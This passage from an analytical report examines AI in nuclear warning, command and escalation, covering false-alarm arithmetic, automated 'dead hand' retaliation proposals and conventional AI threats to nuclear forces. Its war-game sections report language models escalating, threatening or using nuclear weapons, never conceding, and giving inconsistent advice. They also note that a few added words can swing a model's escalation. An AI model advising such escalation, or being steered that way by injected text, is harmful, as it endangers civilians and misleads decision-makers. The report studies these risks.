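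This is because, over 100 million days, the system would detect nearly all of about 100 attacks but also give about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 100 of its 1,100 alarms would be real. The second row of the table shows the same system with a hundredth as many false alarms.

| False-alarm rate (invented) | Attacks detected in 100 million days | False alarms in 100 million days | Chance that an alarm is real |
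|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 days | About 100 | About 1,000 | About 9% |
| 1 in 10 million days | About 100 | About 10 | About 91% |

The detection rate has little effect on these results. If the first system detected only 99% of attacks, about 9% of its alarms would still be real. Evidence that AI misses fewer launches is therefore not enough reason for a leader to believe its alarms.

How likely an alarm is to be real depends as much on the chance of attack as on the false-alarm rate. If the chance of attack rises to 1 in 1,000 per day during a crisis, an alarm from the first system is real about 99% of the time, even though the sensors and software have not changed. Officials who overestimated the danger of war by that much would be almost certain that an alarm was real when it was probably false. The effect of the chance of attack also supports Agahi's point that AI may be good at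 detecting launches but lack the political and military context to judge whether they are a threat.

A second, independent sensor can make alarms much more reliable. Suppose radar wrongly confirms only 1 in 1,000 of the satellites' false alarms and correctly confirms 99.9% of the real attacks they detect. Even in the peacetime case, an alarm confirmed by both systems would be real about 99% of the time. But if one AI model interpreted both sets of data and made the same mistake with each, the radar would add nothing and the figure would return to about 9%.

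No government could run a warning system long enough to prove that its false-alarm rate is as low as 1 in 10 million per day. If the true rate is *r* per day, the chance of seeing no false alarm in *n* days is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To show with 95% confidence that *r* is no higher than 1 in 10 million, testers need the chance calculated at that rate to fall to 5%. This takes about 30 million days without a false alarm, or some 82,000 years.

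Testers could save time by running new software on old recordings, but not nearly enough. If the software raised no false alarms on fifty years of data, or about 18,000 days, that would only show that false alarms came less often than about once in 6,000 days, or some 16 years. At that rate, with the same peacetime chance of attack, only about 0.6% of alarms would be real.

Supporters of AI can fairly reply that the existing systems have not met this standard either. American computers produced four serious false alarms in the eight months from November 1979. The useful comparison is therefore between the new software and the system it would replace, and the software could be worth adopting even if it is far from perfect. But engineers have had decades to find and correct the older systems' faults, and a government that switched to a learning system would lose some of the benefit of that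 experience.

### Whether simulation can fill the gap

Engineers could test the software on 30 million days of simulated warning data, which would take 82,000 years to collect in real time. They could include sunlit clouds, broken sensors and attempts to deceive the software. If it failed, they would have good reason to reject it.

Passing simulated tests would prove much less, because the result would apply only to the faults engineers had thought to simulate. After the 1979 alarm, NORAD's commander said that the precise failure could not be replicated, according to UPI. Engineers who could not reproduce a fault after it happened could hardly count on having simulated the next one. If they also train and test a model with the same simulator, any mistake in the simulator would affect both the model and the test.

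Developers can at least check simulations for launch-detection software against recordings of test launches and of ordinary days, but they have no such check for software that judges whether an enemy has decided to attack. A simulation of that decision would have to assume how the enemy thinks, which is what the leader needs to find out.

Governments could also run new software beside the existing system for several years without letting it raise an alarm. They would learn how often the two disagreed and which was right. Such a trial could show whether the software caught errors that officers missed, but it could not establish a rate of 1 in 10 million.

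Testing advice is harder still. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) found no reliable way to evaluate how language models would act in complex real situations, and too few data and test cases for military use. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly concludes that no method can verify whether an advanced model would make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Researchers have instead tried to learn how models behave by putting them in war games, where players act for governments in an imaginary crisis.

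### The first war games with language models

Rivera and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base. The last had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. Developers have since replaced all five models, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

In each game, eight copies of one model ran eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. They chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace negotiations to nuclear attack. Each game began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack, and the researchers ran each of the five models 10 times from each opening, for 150 games in all. They scored actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use.

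All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the game. Escalation scores sometimes jumped by more than half in a single turn, with no pattern the researchers could predict. Nuclear attacks made up about 7% of the actions GPT-4-Base took, and it once justified an attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." They made up about 0.2% or less of the actions GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 took, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons.

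The researchers called the study a proof of concept and warned that their instructions had probably affected the results. They suspected that the models escalated because international relations scholars write more about how wars escalate than how they subside, but they did not test this.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, showed how much a model's set-up could affect escalation. They repeated the peaceful opening with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They first lowered its "temperature", which controls how random its answers are, from 1 to almost 0, and the average escalation score fell by 48%. Telling the model to consider de-escalation before it acted cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks. They concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature.

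The experiment shows that users can influence a model, but not that the model then gives good advice. It used only one model and one opening, and the score did not measure whether countries achieved their aims, so a model that always gave in would have scored well. The finding should also worry supporters of AI, because if fewer than 50 extra words can more than halve escalation, different words from an aggressive officer or an intruder might increase it.

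### Payne's nuclear crisis games

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, used more recent models in a longer game. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two players led nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

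On every turn, each model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's move and announced what it intended to do. It then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement, and neither model saw the other's choice until both had decided. Nuclear moves had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that made them more severe than the model had chosen.

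The models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a slightly less extreme action that the accident rule escalated to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

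GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one, while its win rate rose from zero to 75%. Payne concludes that a model may appear restrained in one test and become dangerous in another, so safety tests should vary the time available. This matters for nuclear advice because a leader facing incoming missiles also has a deadline.

The rules of the game make these results a poor forecast of a real crisis. After each turn, territory moved to the side that had escalated more, in proportion to the difference between the two actions, and a side that gained enough territory won outright. A model that conceded would normally lose territory, and the models could learn this because they were given the results of earlier turns. Their failure to concede may be due as much to the scoring as to their disposition towards nuclear war. The victory conditions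 also did not count civilian deaths, which would weigh heavily on most real leaders.

Payne answers a related objection, that the Cold War setting steered the models, by pointing out that they behaved differently under identical conditions, so the setting did not fully determine their behaviour. The scoring could still have pushed all three towards escalation while leaving differences between them.

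Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that he could not fully separate the effect of deadlines from the scenarios that contained them. No people played the same games for comparison. He also writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. He wanted to learn how the models reason, partly so that researchers could use them to study crises once they know where the models differ from people.

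### A larger test with a different result

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found far less nuclear use. The study, by CSIS and the company Scale AI, put multiple-choice questions to eight American and Chinese models and collected about 380,000 answers. Specialists wrote 151 scenarios, half about crises and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The models had no opponent and could not win or lose.

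In the crisis scenarios, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models threatened nuclear use much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers. Jensen and colleagues worry that such advice could help make nuclear threats seem normal.

Both studies tested GPT-5.2, which makes them easier to compare. At a rate of 2% of turns, the model would have used nuclear weapons in about one in five of Payne's deadline games, which lasted 11 turns on average, but it used them in every one. The difference probably comes more from the tests than from the model, and neither figure reliably predicts what it would advise in a real crisis.

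The benchmark gives better evidence about consistency, because Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times with the options in random order. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24%, it chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in some answers but not in others. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in crises and also the most likely to choose nuclear use.

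Answers also varied with the country a model was advising. On average, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers for North Korea but 10% for the United States. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine. For three of the eight models, adding sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible strategic strike raised the share of such answers, by up to 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues cite Touchent's finding that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

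The multiple-choice format left out much of what a real adviser might suggest, such as consulting allies or asking for more information. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of crisis questions, models picked it 19% of the time. In those cases, they usually combined the listed options or attached conditions to them.

Jensen and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so they cannot say whether experts would have been more cautious or more consistent than the models. They cite an earlier US-China war game by Lamparth and colleagues in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts, but that game had no nuclear options.

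A study of advice would also need to show whether the model changed what a human leader decided, which neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested. An experienced leader might ignore a reckless suggestion, or might accept it under pressure because of automation bias. Until researchers test this, the clearest practical warning is that the models' answers are inconsistent. A leader who asks once cannot know that the model might have recommended the opposite a moment later. Staff could ask the same question several times and show how much the answers varied, although identical answers could also be wrong.

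## Whether retaliation should ever be automated

Most people who want more AI in nuclear command would still leave the launch order to a person. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, are the best-known exceptions. In 2019 they argued that the United States might need a system that could detect an attack and order retaliation without waiting for the president. Critics reply that submarines already secure retaliation and that nobody can undo a mistaken launch. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system of this kind in the 1980s for its own defence. Researchers have more recently examined whether a government could use automation to make nuclear threats against NATO more believable.

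### The case for an American "dead hand"

A "dead hand" is a system that retaliates even if the country's leaders are dead. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued for one because a president would have so little time to act. Missiles had already cut the warning of an attack from hours to 30 minutes or less, and newer weapons could cut it further. They quoted an engineer at RAND, an American research organisation, who said a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles could fly low to avoid radar and destroy parts of the command system before anyone detected the attack.

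They also argued that deterrence depends on what an adversary believes. If Russia or China thought it could disable American command before the president gave an order, it might risk a first strike even though many American weapons would survive.

Lowther and McGiffin considered three alternatives to automating retaliation. The United States could build forces that would survive a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and trains, but it would have to accept many American deaths before it responded. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming, which they called contrary to American values. Or it could place its own fast weapons close to its adversaries, hoping to push them into arms control. Under the automated option, the president would choose responses in advance, and AI would detect an attack, select the matching response and direct the forces.

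They wrote only that the country "may need" such a system, admitted that AI was "no panacea", and said they were not primarily concerned with which option the government chose. *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in 2024, made a firmer and more specific proposal. A new president would work through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and show the president the chosen response that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would authorise that response itself. The president could switch to automatic during a crisis and tell the adversary so. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree at each stage, and a person would step in if they did not.

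Some of Lowther and McGiffin's argument does not depend on automatic launch. They point out that presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises and would face the decision without practice. Rehearsals could correct that. Manual mode would support the decision and be compatible with the American promise to keep a human in the loop.

The safeguard in automatic mode conflicts with the mode's purpose. The algorithms would be most likely to produce different results for an ambiguous attack, and a person would then have to decide in the few minutes that Lowther and McGiffin consider too short. If the algorithms all used data from the same sensors, they could also all make the same mistake.

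### Submarines and irreversible errors

*Strangelove redux* (Field 2019), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, described the proposal as giving AI control over the launch button. *Whither Skynet* (O'Brien 2019) replied in more detail and disputed the claim that warning time was collapsing. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is hard to track, but over a long distance it is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it would give the president more time. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo could hit a port but could not reach the US nuclear forces' headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast do threaten Washington, as they have for decades.

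Even a successful surprise attack would not disarm the United States, because some of its missile submarines are always at sea. Those submarines would still need an order to launch, as Lowther and McGiffin could reply, but O'Brien listed cheaper ways to provide one, including mobile command posts, sealed letters like those on British submarines, and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight. According to *Out of the Loop*, by the political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz (2025), presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan also delegated launch authority in various circumstances. An officer with that authority might launch without good reason, but could also wait for better information.

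O'Brien doubted that software could cope with the data it would receive in a war. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. O'Brien replied that a Go program always knows where the pieces are, whereas an enemy would feed false data to American sensors and destroy some of them. He did think AI could help analyze intelligence and leave the decision to people. In 1962, American intelligence photographed a Soviet cargo ship at a nuclear storage site and later in Cuba, but analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963, after the missile crisis. O'Brien thought software could make such connections almost at once.

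As a hypothetical example, suppose automatic mode gives a false alarm on 1 day in 100,000 and launches every time. Leaving it on for a 30-day crisis would carry a 0.03% chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake. If the chance of a deliberate attack was 1 in 1,000 per day, or about 3% over the month, the system would have to deter more than 1 in 100 of those attacks to reduce the overall risk. In peacetime, when an attack is far less likely, the same system would add much more risk than it could remove.

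The arithmetic therefore partly supports Lowther and McGiffin, since they suggest automatic mode for a crisis. But testers could not establish that false alarms were that rare. At the rate of the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the chance of at least one in 30 days would be roughly 40%. People recognised all of those alarms as false. The best reason to reject automatic mode is that a mistaken launch cannot be undone, whereas a president with submarines at sea who mistakenly waits can still retaliate later.

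### What the Soviet Union built

From Leonid Brezhnev's time onwards, Soviet leaders feared that American missiles could kill them within minutes. According to David Hoffman's *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, they planned a fully automatic system to retaliate if that happened, then reconsidered and built the semi-automatic one known as Perimeter or Dead Hand.

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how the Soviet Perimeter system worked. Once someone activated it, a network of sensors monitored radiation, ground shocks and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If the sensors detected one, the system would check whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it could not, it would pass the authority to launch to a protected bunker, where Hoffman says three duty officers would have made the decision. Lowther and McGiffin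 add that special missiles would then have launched and transmitted launch codes to the remaining nuclear forces.

On this account, people took the first step, turning the system on, and the last, ordering the launch. Perimeter also waited for nuclear explosions, so a false radar track could not have set it off. The American proposal would be more dangerous in this respect, because in automatic mode it would respond to weapons still in flight. Perimeter may even have made Soviet leaders less likely to launch on a false warning, since they could expect it to retaliate even if they waited and were killed.

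Little public information exists about the Soviet system. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, traced its design to the 1970s and described a test on 13 November 1984, when American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart. Blair wrote that the system could launch thousands of warheads "automatically". West Hawaii Today (2012) reported that it went on combat duty in 1985. *The Dead Hand* (2009), a post on the website of the writer Peter D. Smith, notes that in declassified interviews some former Soviet officials doubted that the system was reliable or ever fully deployed. The interviews also raised the possibility that it needed no human approval. Most accounts include the officers in the bunker, but outsiders cannot be certain that the officers were part of the system.

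Russia probably still has some version of Perimeter. The commander of its missile forces said in 2011 that the system was on combat duty, and a former commander said in 2018 that it had "even been improved", according to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*. Both men had reason to want foreign governments to believe them, and neither statement shows that the system now uses machine learning. ChinaTalk, summarising a point from its interview with two former American officials, wrote that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not. Russia relies more on land-based missiles, so it has more to fear from a surprise attack.

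### Automation as a threat

Perimeter was meant to guarantee retaliation. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz consider a more aggressive use, in which Russia invades Estonia or Poland and threatens a nuclear attack if NATO intervenes. Such a threat is normally hard to believe because NATO might destroy Russia in retaliation.

The economist Thomas Schelling compared this kind of contest to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. An automatic launch system could similarly make a threat more credible, because the leader could not withdraw it and the computer would carry it out even if doing so were suicidal.

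Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on 800 members of the British public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 sitting MPs in October 2024. Participants read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, the Russian military had orders to carry out the threat. In the other, AI would launch automatically when Russia's warning systems detected NATO's action. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the arrangements.

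The first survey also specified whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz left this out of the later surveys because a real system might allow someone to override it. Each member of the public read only one of the two versions, but the MPs read both, in random order, because there were so few of them.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
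|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO acts | About 12 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 percentage points lower |
| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | About 13 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first survey, 20% of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9% of the others. Between 42% and 47% still supported using missiles or aircraft to defend Estonia. Automation did not significantly change how threatening people found Russia or their views on military spending and nuclear disarmament.

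The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both versions, yet were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when a machine was involved, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. They did not test either explanation. They call the results across the three surveys "somewhat inconsistent" and conclude from the MPs' estimates that the incentive to automate is somewhat limited.

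The effect on MPs was also small, since nine percentage points of 117 people is about ten MPs. *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of the study by Schwartz and Horowitz, also compared both threats with a vague warning that did not mention nuclear use. Most of the effect came from the explicit nuclear threat, which raised MPs' opposition to defying Russia by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale. Automation added another 0.18 points.

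Survey answers are also weak evidence of what a government would do. Few MPs are nuclear experts, and in a real crisis the prime minister would have classified intelligence, military advice and allies to consult. The experiment is reasonable evidence that automation could make some people more cautious, but it cannot show that Russia would win such a confrontation.

### Bluffing and NATO's pledges

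Participants in the experiment knew that the automated system was on, but real governments might not. A leader could claim to have automated a launch without doing so, and allied intelligence might be unable to tell, because a switch or a line of code is much harder to observe than a missile. NATO would therefore have reason to suspect a bluff, but Schwartz and Horowitz think that even a partly believed claim could frighten a target, and that a demonstration or public and private statements could make the claim more convincing.

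A leader who wanted to bluff or bargain would also want a secret way to turn the system off. But if NATO suspected that the leader had kept one, the automated threat would lose much of its advantage over an ordinary threat. Removing the off switch would make the threat more credible, but then nobody could stop a launch if Russian sensors mistook a NATO exercise for an attack.

The three nuclear allies gave up automatic retaliation when they promised human control. In theory, this makes nuclear protection of other allies less credible. Charles de Gaulle doubted that an American president would trade New York for Paris, and a machine that retaliated automatically for an attack on an ally would give the president no chance to hesitate. But it would also give allies no chance to be consulted, and one false alarm could draw them all into a nuclear war. NATO can show commitment more safely by stationing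 troops where they would have to fight, as in Estonia, where Britain leads the NATO force.

Lowther and McGiffin could say that, under their proposed automatic mode, the president had already made the decision to retaliate by choosing the responses and turning the system on. That might satisfy the 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, which covers only the decision itself, but it would not satisfy the allies' broader 2022 pledge. Governments could rule out this argument by stating that a choice made in advance does not count as human control of a launch. Britain would then have to explain how its sealed letters differ, and could point out that a submarine commander still has to open the letter and act on it.

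The allies' pledges do not restrain Russia. Its 2026 statement that human involvement plays "a decisive role" would make an automated threat harder to justify, but Moscow could argue that a human had turned the system on. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that threatened governments could declare in advance that they will not back down. Keir Starmer did something similar in November 2024, when he said that Russian nuclear rhetoric would not deter British support for Ukraine. Such a declaration might discourage a bluff, but if the Russian system was real, it would also make it harder for NATO to back down and avoid a nuclear strike.

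## How AI in conventional forces affects nuclear decisions

Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer argue in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (SIPRI, 2025) that a government can keep AI out of its nuclear command system and still use it in ways that push a rival towards nuclear war. AI could help conventional forces find a rival's nuclear weapons, speed up attacks on equipment that serves both nuclear and conventional forces, and shape the intelligence that leaders receive. The pledges of human control concern a state's decisions about its own nuclear weapons, so they barely address the first two uses.

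Most of this danger is inadvertent escalation, in which a government crosses a rival's threshold without expecting to. For example, an attack could go as planned and still lead to an unforeseen nuclear response. Accidental escalation, by contrast, follows from a mistake or an unauthorised act.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Nuclear-armed states protect some of their weapons by hiding them on submarines or on trucks that keep moving. Searching for these weapons produces far more data than analysts can examine, and machine learning is good at picking faint signals out of noise. A government that thought a rival could find most of its hidden weapons might use them early in a crisis for fear of losing them. It might also build more, or plan to launch on warning.

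The best recent evidence on submarines is reassuring. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics, and concluded that none poses a meaningful near-term threat to submarine forces that could survive an attack today. The only real improvement in detection came from using AI to process passive sonar, which listens for a submarine's noise, and that gain was incremental.

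Navies plan submarines 30 to 50 years ahead, so they also have to think about the longer term. Two former American officials interviewed by ChinaTalk disagreed about how long submarines can stay hidden. Pranay Vaddi did not think they would become easy to find soon, though he said that even a 10% increase in risk might change how the United States deploys its forces. Chris McGuire was "profoundly worried" and would not count on such large vessels staying hidden even for the next five to ten years, but he still wanted the United States to build its new submarines. Neither offered technical evidence, so Sanchez's findings are a better guide to the present.

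DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) covered a Chinese study of an AI system that could reportedly detect 95% of submarines, and suggested that the claim might be psychological warfare. Even if the claim were true, its importance would depend on how many submarines a country had at sea. If a navy had a 95% chance of tracking each enemy submarine at a given moment, independently of the others, it would have only about a two in three chance of tracking all of eight submarines. One that it missed could still destroy several cities. Against a country with a single submarine at sea, the minimum that Britain maintains, the navy's chance would be 95%. Tracking would be harder in practice, because it takes more than detecting a submarine once.

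SIPRI similarly expects large and varied nuclear forces to remain relatively secure in the near term, while smaller ones may become more vulnerable. Better tracking alone would not make a disarming strike possible, because the attacker would also need the weapons to destroy many hardened and scattered targets.

Mobile launchers are hard to hit because they can drive away before a missile arrives. Vaddi described a conventional weapon that could circle in the area and attack soon after receiving an order. With such a weapon, the United States would no longer need to reserve a nuclear weapon for that launcher and might eventually manage with a smaller nuclear arsenal. The launcher's owner would have less reason to welcome this, because a president might order a conventional strike more readily than a nuclear one. No country has publicly demonstrated that it can track a nuclear-armed rival's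 mobile launchers well enough to disarm that rival.

But governments and their advisers are already reacting to the prospect. Su and colleagues cite a 2018 study from Tsinghua University in Beijing, which found that China and Russia were increasingly worried about technology for tracking mobile launchers. They also describe a 2024 report from an American nuclear weapons laboratory that cited the threat to submarines as a reason to buy road-mobile missiles. According to SIPRI, concern about American conventional weapons is probably one cause of China's nuclear build-up. Several technologies contribute to these fears, so AI can account for only part of the reaction.

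### Hitting systems with two roles

Nuclear and conventional forces often share equipment, an overlap specialists call entanglement. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and conventional missiles, and some American stealth bombers can carry nuclear weapons or attack ships with conventional ones. Russia's Iskander launchers can fire short-range missiles with either kind of warhead. An attacker might destroy such a system to win a conventional battle, but the system's owner might think the attack was meant to weaken its nuclear forces.

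AI could make this mistake more likely by shortening the time between finding a target and striking it. An image model might correctly identify an Iskander launcher, but the image would not show whether its warhead was nuclear. Staff would have to find that out and judge how Moscow would interpret the loss. A headquarters that approved hundreds of targets a day would have less time to do either.

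Ukraine provides the clearest evidence of what conventional weapons can already do to nuclear forces. In 2024 and 2025, its large-scale use of AI-guided drones damaged Russian early-warning radar sites, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers, according to Su and colleagues. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but in November 2024 it revised its nuclear doctrine to put more emphasis on "aerospace attacks", explicitly including drones. SIPRI attributes this to concern about growing drone incursions.

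The Ukrainian attacks showed that a country without nuclear weapons can damage a nuclear power's strategic forces. They are less informative about AI, because radar sites and parked bombers are fairly easy to find without it. Russia also kept most of its nuclear forces, and might have reacted differently if NATO aircraft had carried out the same strikes.

A second case is the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, when India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues, citing a Pakistani institute, report that the missiles used AI for guidance and target recognition. But Pakistan had so little time because the missile was fast and the distance short, and older guidance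 would not have given it more time.

NATO's nuclear members also have thresholds for nuclear use that a conventional attack could cross. France acknowledged in 2017 that incidents in cyberspace or outer space could lead to nuclear use, and the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". SIPRI describes a hypothetical AI-assisted cyberattack on a space system that supports both conventional and nuclear forces. The victim might respond as if the attacker had targeted its nuclear deterrent.

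American rules on human involvement are looser for conventional weapons than for nuclear ones. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, warns that this difference may complicate norms for platforms that can perform both conventional and nuclear missions. An F-35A carrying conventional bombs would come under the looser rules, even if its target was a Russian radar that warns of nuclear attack.

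### Intelligence that arrives through ordinary channels

Leaders form a view of an adversary from daily briefings long before a missile warning, and software increasingly helps to prepare those briefings. SIPRI divides such software into tools that describe a situation, tools that predict events and tools that recommend action. Even a tool that only describes a situation can influence a decision through its layout and wording.

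Prediction is a particular concern because software is much worse at judging intentions than at tracking objects. In a crisis, a program might correctly detect that Russian launchers had left their base, but also label the movement "preparing to strike", which would be a guess. If an analyst put both in one summary, a minister might give the guess as much weight as the observation.

Such an error would be most dangerous in a country that can launch within minutes. Requiring several people to authorise nuclear use could help catch it, though the United States, Russia and France each give one leader sole authority.

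Armed forces already use AI to prepare intelligence, as NATO does with its Maven system. The claim that this would push a leader towards nuclear use is still a projection, with no public case of an AI-made assessment changing a nuclear decision. The experimental support for the claim is also weaker than SIPRI suggests. SIPRI's paper cites war games by Rivera and colleagues as evidence that language models chose more escalatory options than human participants, but those games had no human players.

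### The part played by allies without nuclear weapons

Russia's 2024 doctrine reserves the right to use nuclear weapons in response to aggression by a non-nuclear state supported by a nuclear state. Each of NATO's 29 non-nuclear members could fit that description in a war. Russian planners therefore have reason to watch those countries' conventional forces as well as American, British and French ones.

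Norway, for example, watches the waters around Russia's northern submarine bases. It might want AI-enhanced passive sonar, the one improvement that Sanchez considers real, to protect shipping from Russian attack submarines. But the same microphones would also pick up submarines carrying nuclear missiles, and Russia could not be sure what Norway would do with the data or whether it would share them with the United States.

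The second danger comes from long-range missiles. Germany, Poland and Finland have air-launched cruise missiles that can fly hundreds of kilometres. In a war they might fire them at Russian airfields, command posts or Iskander units, some of which also have nuclear roles. The three nuclear allies' pledge applies only to decisions about using nuclear weapons, so it does not cover a Finnish decision to strike a Russian radar.

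Allies have good reasons to want these capabilities. Russia could use Iskanders to fire conventional missiles at their cities, and a country that ruled out attacking the launchers would let Russia fight from safety. Kliman (2026) writes in *Guidelines for Advancing Transatlantic Defense Tech Collaboration* that modern warfare increasingly depends on large numbers of cheap systems that can use AI to "find, fix, and finish targets". Companies are also offering allies software to speed up command. Scale, an American AI company, has proposed AI agents for NATO problems that range from escalation in the Baltic to the GIUK Gap, the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain through which Russian submarines reach the Atlantic. This is a sales proposal and does not show that any ally has bought the software for that purpose.

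### The Atlantic Council's study

*How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) found that using AI in an attack does not by itself make nuclear war more likely. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, carried out the study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, which funded it.

Kunertova reviewed public documents and interviewed experts. The Atlantic Council then held an unclassified, off-the-record workshop in Washington for policy specialists and scholars, after which she developed scenarios of how military AI might change over the next decade. The study covered the vulnerabilities of military AI in general, but Kunertova also considered the unusual question of whether a state might deliberately use a nuclear weapon to disable an opponent's AI. A nuclear explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage computers and communications.

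Workshop participants considered a fast, lethal attack on the Baltic region by a large number of AI-enabled drones. They ranked seven possible responses:

| Response | How participants placed it |
|---|---|
| Diplomacy; electronic warfare, such as jamming | First, often used together |
| Conventional strikes; cyberattack; lasers and microwave weapons | Second |
| Economic sanctions | A medium-term tool, too slow for an immediate response |
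| Nuclear weapon designed for its electromagnetic pulse | Least probable and most escalatory |

Participants agreed that using the nuclear option over NATO territory would be unacceptable. Their objections included proportionality, the taboo on nuclear use, and the risk that it would encourage other countries to acquire such weapons or make larger nuclear strikes more likely. Kunertova describes the list as a ranking by escalatory potential, but it also seems to reflect which responses participants preferred and how quickly each would work.

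The main finding was that escalation depends on the choice of target, the physical damage and the casualties, not on the use of AI. Participants saw having enemy troops nearby as more escalatory than an AI-powered swarm. This makes sense, since a government whose soldiers have died is unlikely to care much whether a person or a program steered the drone. But participants did not judge every weapon by its effects alone. They rejected the electromagnetic pulse partly because it came from a nuclear weapon, even though an explosion high in the air would cause little or no fallout.

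The workshop provides limited evidence about how a real crisis would develop. The participants discussed one scenario, without classified information, and the study does not report how many took part. They considered how NATO should respond to an attack on its own territory, so the workshop provides little evidence about how Russia would respond if NATO's AI helped to find or destroy Russian nuclear weapons.

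### Where the study and SIPRI differ

Both institutions expect military AI to increase some risks. The Atlantic Council's summary of the study acknowledges that accidents and inadvertent escalation "become more likely" as armed forces add AI components. When SIPRI published its 2020 report on the subject, it warned against adopting the technology too early but thought AI was unlikely to trigger nuclear use.

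Kunertova's main finding is also compatible with SIPRI's argument. If the target matters most, AI becomes dangerous when it makes it possible to attack nuclear launchers, submarines or warning radars. The workshop tested whether people react more strongly to an attack because it uses AI, while SIPRI is concerned with attacks that might be impossible, or less tempting, without AI.

Kunertova and SIPRI disagree more about how seriously to take a rival's fear of losing its nuclear forces. In the scenario Kunertova considers most plausible, AI gives armed forces a real advantage without making adversaries feel more threatened. In another of her scenarios, "Minority report", nuclear powers see AI-aided reconnaissance as a direct threat to their ability to retaliate, but largely because of hype. SIPRI treats such fears as already influencing Russian and Chinese policy. Current evidence supports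 Kunertova's view that the technology falls short of the claims about it, but also SIPRI's view that governments are worried anyway.

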